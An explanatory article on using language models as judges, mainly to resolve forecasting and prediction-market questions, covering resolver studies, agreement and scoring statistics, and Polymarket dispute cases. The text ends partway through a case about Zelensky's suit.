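# AI models as judges: from resolving forecasting questions to grading other kinds of work

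## What an AI judge does and how its verdicts are checked

An AI judge is a language model, with or without search tools, that gives a verdict or score on a claim or a piece of work. Researchers use AI judges to rank chatbots, to mark other models' test answers and, more recently, to decide how forecasting questions turned out. Forecasting questions have the strictest rules of these tasks, because someone writes down in advance what counts as Yes and later events determine the answer. Most other work that people would like a machine to judge, such as a legal memo, a medical answer or an essay, has looser criteria and no event that settles the answer.

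### One question from start to finish

On 17 April 2023 Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events, asked whether Starship, SpaceX's large rocket, would lift off before 1 May. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reprints the question with its full record. SpaceX had received a launch licence on 14 April and had called off an attempt on the 17th because of a frozen valve. The resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as Yes or No, were one sentence long. The answer would be Yes if Starship left the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April.

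That sentence settles cases the title leaves open. For example, a rocket would count if it blew up a minute after leaving the pad, but not if it blew up on the pad. The first crowd forecast on record was 72.5%. Metaculus resolved the question Yes on 20 April, ten days before it was due to close.

Much of the difficulty lies in writing such criteria. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes and resolves forecasting questions. The question-writing model has two main requirements. It must define every relevant term, and a source that settles the question must exist on the resolution date. If the question is whether Putin and Zelensky will meet, for example, the model must specify what counts as a meeting. When a concept is hard to define, they suggest a measurable substitute, such as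 more than ten missiles fired within 24 hours in place of "war" between China and Taiwan. They also warn against questions that depend on a one-off consultancy report that may never be published.

Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to deserve the effort. This limit is realistic, since an expert who resolved a sample of the questions from Bosse and colleagues by hand, with AI assistance, took an average of 13 minutes per question.

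Bosse and colleagues kept 1,499 of 14,073 draft questions, after removing duplicates and every draft that fell short of the top rating for quality, clarity or ease of automatic resolution. A resolver therefore judges questions already selected for being decidable. Legal memos and essays are not screened this way, so findings from forecasting may not generalise to them.

### Forecasting, resolving and grading

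Forecasting means estimating what will happen. On 17 April nobody could know whether the valve would hold, and a forecast of 72.5% was a reasonable summary of the evidence. Resolving means establishing what did happen, under criteria fixed beforehand. By the evening of 20 April, this took a few minutes with a news site. Grading means deciding how good a piece of work is. Someone grading an engineer's report on the launch has to decide what a good report contains, since there is no event to look up.

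AI systems have become strong forecasters, but their forecasting results are not evidence of how well they judge. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) relays the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten Metaculus professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (p = 0.935). A resolver has to find the evidence that now exists and apply a rule to it, sometimes against common sense, whereas a forecaster weighs incomplete evidence. Every forecasting score also depends on somebody having resolved the questions correctly.

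### The steps of a resolver

A resolver is an AI judge that decides how a forecasting question turned out, starting from the question's resolution criteria. Bosse and colleagues built a resolver that polls three AI agents and calls in a fourth when they disagree. They instruct each agent to read the criteria extremely literally and to let them override any reasonable interpretation of the question. Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract for the same reason. Forecasters agreed to be scored on that text, so a resolver that improves on it afterwards is unfair to those who read it carefully.

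The agents must then search for the source that the criteria name, without stopping at the first snippet that suggests an answer. One good document can establish a Yes, but a No often requires showing that nothing happened over several months. A lack of press coverage is good evidence that a prominent event didn't happen, but it is nearly worthless as evidence about an obscure administrative decision.

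The resolver then has to check whether the evidence it found meets the question's criteria. If the criteria name a government agency's table, a newspaper's paraphrase of that table is only a clue. An event one day outside the question's window does not count. Sources also disappear. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a question that depends on a media outlet that later ceases to exist. Metaculus's policy is to substitute a functional equivalent unless the question forbids it, so even human resolvers use some judgment in deciding what counts as equivalent.

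The resolver only then chooses Yes, No, or annulment, which voids the question because nobody can decide it under its own criteria. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the state of the world is unclear, for instance when reports conflict, and as Annulled when the state of the world is clear but the question is flawed. Bosse and colleagues use annulment for both. They also require a written argument with every link and search query, plus a list of its weakest points, so that a person can find a mistake quickly.

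### Other ways of asking for a verdict

Most AI judges work on something other than forecasts and answer in a different form. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) set out formats that remain standard in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits work for which numerical scores have no clear meaning, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six systems to 190 for twenty. In single-answer grading, the judge scores each answer by itself. This requires fewer judgments, but the judge may miss small differences between answers, and scores may shift when a different model does the judging. Reward models, which developers train to output a number for an answer, also score one answer at a time, and the answer with the higher score counts as the preferred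 one, as *JudgeBench* (2024) explains.

A judge can also compare the work with a reference answer, a known correct answer supplied in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, sometimes passed wrong solutions to elementary mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately. In a test on ten problems, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. To correct this, the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the candidate answers, then gave it that solution as the reference. The failures fell to 3 of 20, though the sample is very small. Because the reference came from the judge itself, this method could keep the judge from being misled by the candidate answers but could not help with problems beyond its ability.

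The remaining format is the rubric, a list of separate criteria, often with points. A rubric for a report on the Starship launch might give two points for the correct liftoff time and three for identifying the cause of the earlier delay, and deduct one for any unsupported figure. Resolution criteria resemble a rubric with a single line, but less so when the rubric includes a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly", because two competent readers can disagree about whether the same page meets it.

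### Three kinds of ground truth

Testers evaluate an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with a ground truth, and the strength of the available ground truth varies widely.

A recorded outcome is the strongest check on a verdict. Starship left the pad on 20 April regardless of what any judge or expert thought. But someone has to read the record, and records change. Statistical agencies revise their figures, and Metaculus sometimes re-resolves a question after finding an error. Tests of AI resolvers often rely on one person's careful reading of the sources, which is very good evidence of the outcome but not the outcome itself.

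A reference answer is a weaker check because a person wrote it. An exam's answer key can contain mistakes or go out of date. It may also list only one of several correct answers, so a judge that correctly accepts another will look wrong. Someone must also judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

When testers compare an AI judge's verdict with expert opinion, they have no fact to check it against, and experts also disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose between pairs of chatbot answers. Two people who looked at the same pair agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner, and 63% of the time with ties counted. If an AI judge disagrees with one of these people, the disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove the verdict right either, since the judge and the expert may both be swayed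 by confident prose.

A judge that matches 90% of recorded outcomes is wrong on about a tenth of them. If it matches 90% of expert opinions instead, its error rate could be higher or lower than that, and we can't tell which from the study that produced the figure.

### Measures

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the ground truth, and it depends heavily on the items. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a forecaster's claim to get 85% of questions right means nothing unless we know how hard the questions were, and that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. For judges, part of the problem is that one label is often much more common than the other, and arithmetic can correct for this imbalance.

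Cohen's kappa does so by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. If A is the observed agreement and C the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose experts examine 100 claims and find 85 sound and 15 faulty, and an AI judge then goes through the same claims:

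| | Experts: sound | Experts: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: sound | 85 | 10 | 95 |
| Judge: faulty | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 90 claims. Two raters who assigned these labels at random, in the same proportions, would agree with probability C = 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815), or about 0.46. The low figure reflects a real failing, since the judge missed ten of the fifteen faulty claims, which it was presumably meant to catch. A judge that called every claim sound would have 85% agreement and a kappa of zero. If the judge and the experts had each split their labels evenly, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Because kappa depends on the mix of labels, it is hard to compare kappas from different collections of items.

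Test-retest reliability is how often a judge gives the same verdict when asked again about the same item. It detects noise. A judge that errs at random on a tenth of yes-or-no items, independently each time, will repeat itself on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. A judge that makes the same mistakes every time will repeat itself on all of them, as will one that approves everything. A reliable judge can therefore lack validity, meaning that its verdicts don't track the quality they are meant to measure. Zheng and colleagues tested a related kind of consistency, whether a verdict stays the same when the order of two answers is swapped. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but they cautioned that higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy.

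The Brier score of a probability forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better. The first crowd forecast on Starship scored (0.725 − 1)² = 0.076, and would have scored 0.526 if the rocket had stayed on the ground. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true probability is p, the expected score of a forecast f is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p. Researchers can apply the same formula to a judge that reports how confident it is in each verdict.

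### From administrators to language models

On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve public questions. For a small number of questions that it thinks could rank in the top 1% by impact, the company appoints a resolution council, a person or group named in the criteria whose decision settles the question. Councils let people ask questions that would otherwise be hard to resolve. Many of the questions in *Long list of AI questions*, a collection on the Effective Altruism Forum, rely on a council's subjective judgment for this reason. But these questions have a weaker ground truth, because forecasters are predicting what the council will decide, and that decision is itself expert opinion.

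ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, resolves some of its questions without judgment, so no language model has to interpret anything. It generates these questions by filling fixed templates from public data series (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). One example is whether the average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, France, will be higher on a given date than on the day forecasts are due. A program compares the two numbers every night, and revises the resolution if the provider revises its data. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives other examples from the September 2025 round, such as whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. But the method only works for subjects that the data series cover, and Bosse and colleagues object that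 it yields questions which are trivial or closely correlated with one another. ForecastBench takes the rest of its questions from Metaculus and similar platforms. It waits for the platform to resolve them, and until then uses the crowd's latest forecast as a provisional answer.

The use of language models as judges developed separately, from the need to compare chatbots. By 2023 several groups had tried asking one model to assess another's answers. Zheng and colleagues had done so in a blog post that March, and in June they published the first systematic study of the practice, which they named "LLM-as-a-judge". They collected answers from six models to 80 two-part questions and compared GPT-4's preferences with about 3,000 human votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Chance agreement was 50%, so these rates correspond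 to kappas of about 0.70 and 0.62. Including ties, the rates were 66% and 63%, and chance agreement was 33%.

A judge with average taste and little noise should agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so the 85% doesn't show that GPT-4 judged better than people did. Suppose each person sides with the majority view 89.4% of the time, independently of the others. Two people will then agree on 81% of pairs, while a judge that always chose the majority view would agree with any one of them on 89.4%. The study measured which answers people liked, and the paper acknowledges that this combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single preference.

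The method still spread quickly, because it was cheap and human votes were slow. *FairJudge* (2026) lists later systems, including JudgeLM and PandaLM, which their developers trained specifically as judges, and Prometheus, which grades against an explicit rubric. These judges mostly worked from the text they were given. Resolvers such as the one Bosse and colleagues built also search the web, and they judge events that leave a record.

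## AI resolvers tested against known outcomes

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch give the fullest public account of how often a resolver gets outcomes wrong. They built their resolver because a benchmark for forecasters needs many questions. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. A person would need about 325 hours to resolve their 1,499 questions at 13 minutes each.

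### Making and filtering the questions

The process started from 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts for S&P 500 companies. An AI agent with web search read each text and proposed up to seven rough questions, and another agent wrote precise criteria for each question. In earlier trials without search, models had invented sources or asked about matters that were already settled, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when its launch had already moved to 2026.

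This produced 14,073 drafts, which were supposed to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Besides the agents that rated quality, clarity and resolvability, another agent made a quick forecast on each draft so that the researchers could drop trivial questions. So few forecasts fell below 2% or above 98% that the researchers kept those questions.

The resolvability check matters most for the later results. The agent had to open the source named in the criteria, confirm that it was free to read, and find the relevant figure in it. The agent was told that the future resolver would have the same tools and a similar budget, so a page it couldn't reach now would probably be out of reach then too. A draft was kept only if the agent put the chance of a successful resolution above 95%. Bosse and colleagues don't report how many drafts failed only this check, or how the resolver would have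 done on them.

A check of this kind can catch a missing source, but it can't predict later events. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet cryptocurrency on events, and asked which markets users would later dispute. Half of the markets had ended in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from later developments, such as conflicting reports, rather than from visible faults in the wording.

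### Resolving the questions and checking the answers

The resolver ran between 15 and 22 January 2026. Its three main agents used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, two with the same prompt and one with a different one. A fourth agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, broke ties. The resolver resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled 5.

The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. Opus, the tiebreaker, agreed with the majority 74% of the time when two agents formed one, so it overturned at most about 34 outcomes. The two agents with identical prompts gave different verdicts on 70 questions, a test-retest reliability of 95.3%. The agent with the other prompt differed from each of them on about 100 questions. Some of the disagreement therefore came from the prompt wording and some from random variation.

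Bosse and colleagues looked for mistakes that all the agents shared by hiring an expert forecaster to resolve a random sample of 100 questions carefully by hand. The resolver and the expert differed on four questions. The resolver had recorded one Yes that should have been No and one No that should have been Yes. It had also given a definite answer to two questions that the expert annulled.

The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9% from these four errors, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is above 4% because they started by assuming that every error rate was equally likely, which gives (4 + 1) / (100 + 2). A resolver described as "95% accurate" might be right anywhere from about 90% to 98% of the time.

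### Where the resolver went wrong

Most of the data needed for the questions appeared in several places, so an agent could often succeed without reaching the official source. Agents had trouble when they needed one particular source. Bosse and colleagues found that most current agents struggled with websites that require filling in a form, pages that load data only after a click, and figures deep in long PDFs.

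One question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to its list under either of two executive orders. The list is a searchable database, but a resolver can establish a No only by going through all the additions over eleven weeks and checking which order each one falls under. The Gemini agents got the question wrong because they relied on a lack of search results. The question had passed the resolvability filter, which suggests that the checking agent confirmed that the source existed but didn't try the full search needed to answer it.

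The lack of press coverage was just as unhelpful in resolving whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable. A person would have to find every place where such a notice could have been published and check each one.

Some questions also depend on what a web page contained at an earlier date. One was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road-safety programme on its website between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini looked at the current page and based its answer on a "last updated" date within the window. But a page updated in November may list awards that were already there in September. Depending on its prompt, Opus 4.5 either recognised that it could not verify the answer or retrieved old copies of the page from the Wayback Machine, a web archive.

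The Gemini agents also would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions on their own. All five annulments came from Opus. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to accept search snippets at face value without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. The instructions may have contributed, since the published prompt asks for True or False as the resolution and mentions annulment mainly in a separate field for weaknesses in the argument.

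The expert annulled three questions because the data needed to resolve them did not exist. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one set of figures, and for the other two questions the permitted sources never published what was asked for. The resolver annulled only one of the three. If 3% of the full set should have been annulled, that is about 45 questions, but the resolver annulled five. About 40 questions with no proper answer would therefore count towards forecasters' scores.

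### What "95% accurate" means

The headline figure combines 98% accuracy on the questions that the expert could decide (95 of 97) with only one correct answer on the three that nobody could decide. Three questions are very few, but almost no questions in the full set were annulled, which also suggests that the resolver was poor at noticing when there was no clear record to read.

A resolver that answered No to every question would have been right about 71% of the time, so the agreement rate here also needs to be corrected for chance. If the resolver and the expert each answered Yes to 29% of questions and No to 71%, they would agree by chance on 0.29² + 0.71² = 59% of them. The observed agreement of 96% then gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90. The ends of the error interval give kappas of roughly 0.76 and 0.96.

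The same imbalance can hide how often a resolver misses events. A resolver that missed one in ten real Yes outcomes would lose only about three points of accuracy. A random sample of 100 questions should contain about 29 Yes questions, and the expert found one Yes question that the resolver had marked No. This result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from near zero to more than 15%.

The check relied on a single expert, who worked with AI assistance. If the assistant's searches missed the same obscure record as the resolver, the expert would have confirmed a wrong answer and the measured error rate would be too low. The expert spent up to 55 minutes on the hardest questions, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

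The figure also applies only to questions that passed the filter. An agent much like the resolver had already judged each of them more than 95% likely to be resolvable, and the resolver then got about 95% of them right. That is a good result for the whole system, since a benchmark designer can discard awkward questions, but it is weaker evidence about a resolver that has to answer every question it is given. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), the best system tested got only 83% of 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi right, though it used weaker models and a single search per question.

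### How wrong outcomes distort forecasting scores

Benchmarks treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so a resolver's errors pass straight into the forecasters' Brier scores. Suppose the resolver flips a share e of outcomes at random. Let d be the distance between a forecast and the true outcome, so that a forecast of 90% for something that happened has d = 0.1. The forecast scores d² when the resolver is right and (1 − d)² when it is wrong. The expected score is

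(1 − e)d² + e(1 − d)² = d² + e(1 − 2d)

With 5% of outcomes flipped, scores change as follows:

| Forecast for an event that happened | Score with correct outcomes | Expected score with 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.050 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.770 |

A forecaster who was certain and correct now does no better than one who said 90%. A forecast of 95% gets the best expected score, 0.0475, because the expression is smallest when d equals e. Random errors reward hedging and improve the expected scores of forecasters who were badly wrong.

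Much of the effect of these errors is the same for all forecasters and doesn't change their ranking. For two forecasters at distances a and b from the truth, the gap between their scores shifts by 2e(a − b). If the flip rate e is 5% and their forecasts are on average five percentage points apart, the shift is 0.005. Only two of the four errors in the human check were flips, so e may be closer to 2% for this resolver. The missed annulments are a different problem because they add outcomes that no forecaster could have predicted from the criteria.

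Shifts of this size now matter because the leading forecasters are very close. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that BTF-2, a FutureSearch benchmark with 1,417 questions, can detect differences of 0.004. On its successor, BTF-3, FutureSearch lists its own system 0.005 ahead of Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra 0.002 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. FutureSearch calls the first gap statistically significant but not the second. The significance test resamples the questions but keeps the recorded outcomes, so it can't detect a resolver that errs in one forecaster's favour.

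FutureSearch has fully automated both writing and resolving BTF-3 questions. The leaderboard describes careful checks that models had not already seen the answers, but it gives no error rate for the resolutions. Epoch AI, an independent research group, republishes the scores on its *BTF-3* page. For BTF-2, FutureSearch released a written explanation with citations for each resolution, so outsiders can at least look for mistakes.

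Real errors are also unlikely to be random. A resolver that overlooks obscure events records too many No answers, which favours forecasters who lean towards No. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts of 37% to 42%, while only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. Missed events could explain a little of this gap, but the resolver would have had to miss about one real Yes in five to explain all of it, even for the model with the lowest average. Most of the gap therefore probably arose because the models overestimated the chance of Yes.

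### Gemini as both resolver and top forecaster

Gemini 3 Pro, whose resolutions helped to score the forecasts, also had the lowest, and so best, Brier score as a forecaster. It scored 0.134, against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.155 for GPT-5 Mini, 0.165 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model's mistaken belief about how an institution works may influence both its forecast and its later reading of thin evidence, in which case a wrong forecast could be scored as correct. This is not quite self-preference, where a judge favours its own model's output, because the resolution prompt did not include the forecasts.

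Bosse and colleagues report no control for this. They could have scored the forecasters again on the 100 questions that the expert resolved, or had a different company's model resolve the whole set. They report that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in all 10,000 random resamplings of the questions, but every resampling used the same outcomes.

Shared errors would have to be large to explain Gemini 3 Pro's whole lead of 0.015 over GPT-5. If 2% of questions were resolved wrongly, Gemini's forecasts on those questions would have to be about 37 percentage points closer to the wrong answer than GPT-5's. At 5%, they would have to be 15 points closer, which is more plausible. Gemini 3 Pro also made its forecasts from research that GPT-5 had gathered, and the two older Gemini models came last, so the resolver did not obviously favour its own family. Gemini 3 Pro's first place is probably genuine, but the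 size of its lead is less certain. Shared errors would matter much more if the lead were only 0.005.

### Tests on prediction markets

Two blockchain organisations have tested resolvers on Polymarket, where real money depends on the verdict. Both provide "oracles", systems that supply automated contracts with facts about the outside world, and each published its own results.

In Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 1,660 outcomes from markets with more than $100,000 in trading. The system rewrote each question with explicit dates, searched the web, collected the full text of the pages it found, and reasoned from them to an answer. It matched Polymarket's resolution 89.3% of the time overall, with rates of 99.7% for sports, 85.0% for cryptocurrency and 84.3% for politics. If those were the only categories, sports made up about 30% of the test,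 and a different mix would have changed the overall rate.

The mistakes clustered around time and counting. For example, the system had trouble determining whether Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, or whether one announcement came before another. Chainlink notes that news articles rarely record such details because few readers care how often someone used a word. Adding explicit dates to the questions improved accuracy.

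The other organisation, UMA, runs the system that settles most disputes on Polymarket. Its Truth Bot sends questions about sports scores and asset prices to a program that queries a data provider directly. It sends most other questions to Perplexity, an AI search service. A supervising component then reviews the answer and can trigger another attempt. UMA (2025) announced accuracy "upwards of 90%" after more than 3,000 markets, but its figure for all markets combined was about 78%.

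The 95% figure leaves out markets that ended in a 50-50 split or a verdict of "too early". UMA says that the bot gives only answers it can fully defend, and that this caution explains most of the difference between 78% and 95%. If the 78% figure counts every excluded case as an error, about 18% of the markets were excluded. The 95% figure is the more useful summary if a person takes over when the bot holds back.

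Accuracy also varied by subject, from 99.3% for sports and asset prices to 72% for markets on how often a speaker will say a certain word. The bot still did much better than a prototype from about a year earlier, which got about 60% right, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025).

The bot had help that a resolver would lack elsewhere. It started work only after a person had proposed an answer, according to a later post by UMA (2025). The supervising component also rejected any answer if the market price implied at least 85% confidence in the opposite. By then many traders have seen the result, so the price often reveals it. The published accuracy therefore measures the bot and the market together, and doesn't show how the bot would do on a question that nobody had bet on.

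Wen and colleagues ran a newer, harder test on 259 Polymarket markets that users had disputed. They asked five models to search for evidence from before the final decision and took each model's majority answer from three runs. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's final vote on 89.6% of markets. A search version of GPT-4o was more consistent than ordinary GPT-4o but, if the votes were right, less accurate. It gave the same answer in all three runs on 86% of markets, compared with 64% for ordinary GPT-4o, but matched the vote on only 71%, compared with 78%.

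| Test | Resolver | Questions | Ground truth | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | Three Gemini 3 Pro agents, with Opus 4.5 as tiebreaker | 100 from a set filtered for resolvability | One expert's reading of the sources | 96% |
| Chainlink | GPT-4o with web search | 1,660 Polymarket outcomes | Polymarket's resolution | 89.3% |
| UMA | Truth Bot | More than 3,000 Polymarket markets | Polymarket's resolution | 78%, or 95% after exclusions |
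| Wen and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1, best of five models | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | UMA's final vote | 89.6% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the resolvers, because the models, questions and ground truths all differ. Chainlink used an older model than Bosse and colleagues did, and it did not select questions for ease of automatic resolution. Either difference could explain its lower score on politics. None of these tests ran the same resolver on both filtered and unfiltered questions, which would be needed to separate the two effects. In both company tests, accuracy was nearly perfect when a data provider published the exact fact in question, and lower when the resolver had to assemble the answer itself.

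### Can AI models write questions worth resolving?

The resolver's results would mean little if the questions were poor, and professional question writers doubt that AI models can write good ones. Adler leads the question team at Good Judgment, a forecasting company. *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) describes an exercise there in which Adler and a colleague used a detailed prompt to ask four chatbots for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine.

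Each chatbot had its own weaknesses. ChatGPT tended to write questions about action by the United Nations, although Russia can veto Security Council resolutions. Gemini's questions depended on exact casualty counts being available, and its rules about sources were inconsistent. Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without explaining how to measure them. Grok often wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the fighting had ended.

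The annulment figures are evidence against part of this criticism. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, where people write the questions. The interval around their estimate, 1.1% to 8.4%, just includes the Metaculus rate. The comparison also favours the machine-written questions, because they ran for less than three months and had passed a filter that removed 89% of the drafts. Adler was judging what chatbots write before any such filter. Models may well write many bad questions and still be able to discard most of them.

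Adler also complained that some questions are not worth asking, which annulment rates don't measure. A question about a UN resolution that Russia is certain to veto, for example, will resolve No without difficulty. Bosse and colleagues had outside forecasters rate 149 of the filtered questions. The forecasters accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and called 8.1% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The researchers also noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, a common type, almost always resolved No.

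### Who resolves questions now

People still settle the difficult cases on the large public platforms. Metaculus resolves public questions itself, and its staff write and curate the questions for its AI forecasting tournaments. According to Kota, an internal team at Kalshi checks outcomes against sources named in advance and passes ambiguous cases to a review committee.

On Polymarket, somebody proposes an answer and puts up a bond, and the answer stands if nobody objects within about two hours. If somebody objects, the matter can go to a vote among holders of UMA's token, and Polymarket expects the whole process to take four to six days. In August 2025 UMA introduced an approved list of proposers to reduce premature and low-quality answers, but left disputes open to the wider vote. An audit by the security firm OpenZeppelin indicates that the second version of Polymarket's contracts keeps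 the same basic procedure.

UMA has described its goal as a system in which "AI proposes and humans decide". In mid-2025 its bot was only publishing recommendations alongside those of human proposers. But leaving the decision to human voters doesn't make an unclear rule clearer. In June 2026 a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran was in dispute over the word "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

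## Disputed prediction markets as case reports

The Iran market stalled over an interim agreement, which according to Dina may not have met the contract's requirement of permanent peace. Disputes like this resemble case reports in medicine. A case report can show that a drug can damage the liver, but not how often, because doctors write up the patients who fell ill. Reporters likewise write about the markets that went wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compares judging prediction markets by such stories to judging self-driving taxis by stories about run-over cats.

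Disputes are rare. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 in Polymarket's records up to October 2025, or 0.4%. Coinlive reports that a Bloomberg analysis put the share below 1% in April 2026, with disputes more common in larger markets. Neither figure is an error rate, because traders who have lost money sometimes dispute correct outcomes, and a wrong outcome in a tiny market may go undisputed.

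### How token holders settle a dispute

Proposing an outcome on Polymarket required a $750 bond in early 2025, according to CoinDesk (2025). After two challenges, UMA's token holders vote, with each vote weighted by the tokens behind it. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. Astral Codex Ten explains that everyone therefore tries to pick the answer that others will pick, and the true answer is the natural one to converge on. Holders also have a longer-term reason to be honest, since the token would lose its value if nobody trusted the votes. Hart Lambur, UMA's chief executive, made this argument to DL News and said he had seen no evidence of collusion.

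The system rewards agreement with the majority, which is the same as rewarding accuracy only when the truth is obvious to everyone. A $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States shows how voters can be rewarded for an inaccurate answer. In March 2025 the price of Yes rose from 9% to 100% in about a day, although the countries had reached no official agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten, holders of Yes pushed for a vote while Polymarket's staff were away. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch, and Polymarket then changed its recommendation to Yes. The final vote was 99% Yes. Polymarket called the result unexpected but refused refunds.

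A lopsided vote is poor evidence that a case was clear. In June 2026, 98.6% of voting power went to No in a Polymarket dispute over whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May, although Strategy had disclosed selling 32 bitcoin in the last days of that month (The Block, *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*).

Critics object mainly to who holds the votes. Bloomberg found that nine of the more than 6,400 wallets that had voted over three years held nearly half the voting power and almost always won. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by The Defiant, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. This doesn't prove that the large holders acted together, since the rules reward everyone for joining the majority. The evidence of conflicts of interest is more direct. Finance Magnates'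 *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) reports that a prominent voter known as Scout admitted to regularly voting on contracts while holding positions in them. In July, Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) covered a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

### Venezuela: two sources that conflict

Polymarket's rules for the Venezuelan presidential election of July 2024 made official information from Venezuela the primary source, but added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". The electoral commission declared that Nicolás Maduro had won with 51.2% of the vote, and the price of a Maduro win rose to 95%, according to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*. The opposition published its own figures showing that Edmundo González had won. UMA's voters chose González. CriptoNoticias put the bets at $6.1 million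 and reported Polymarket's explanation that credible reports were sufficient.

The text supports both answers. "Primary" suggests that official information takes precedence, while "also suffice" suggests that press reports are enough on their own. Metaculus used similar wording, "or other credible sources", and resolved its question for Maduro. Manifold, another forecasting site, avoided the ambiguity by tying its question to whoever the electoral commission declared the winner. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a blog post comparing the three questions, argues that Polymarket's wording pointed to Maduro, but not clearly.

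Bosse and colleagues told their agents to read criteria extremely literally, but a literal reading doesn't settle which of these clauses takes priority. The rules needed an order of precedence, or a requirement that the sources agree. Fortune (2024) reports that Polymarket's $3.6 billion market on that year's US election resolved after the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had all called the race. If a rule requires named outlets to agree, the market stays unresolved until they do.

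### The Zelensky suit: a vague word and voters with a stake

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had vowed not to wear a suit until the war was over. In 2025 traders bet on whether he would appear in one on camera between 22 May and 30 June. On 24 June he attended a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that were apparently made of the same fabric but had an unusual cut. The BBC called the outfit a "black suit", according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*.

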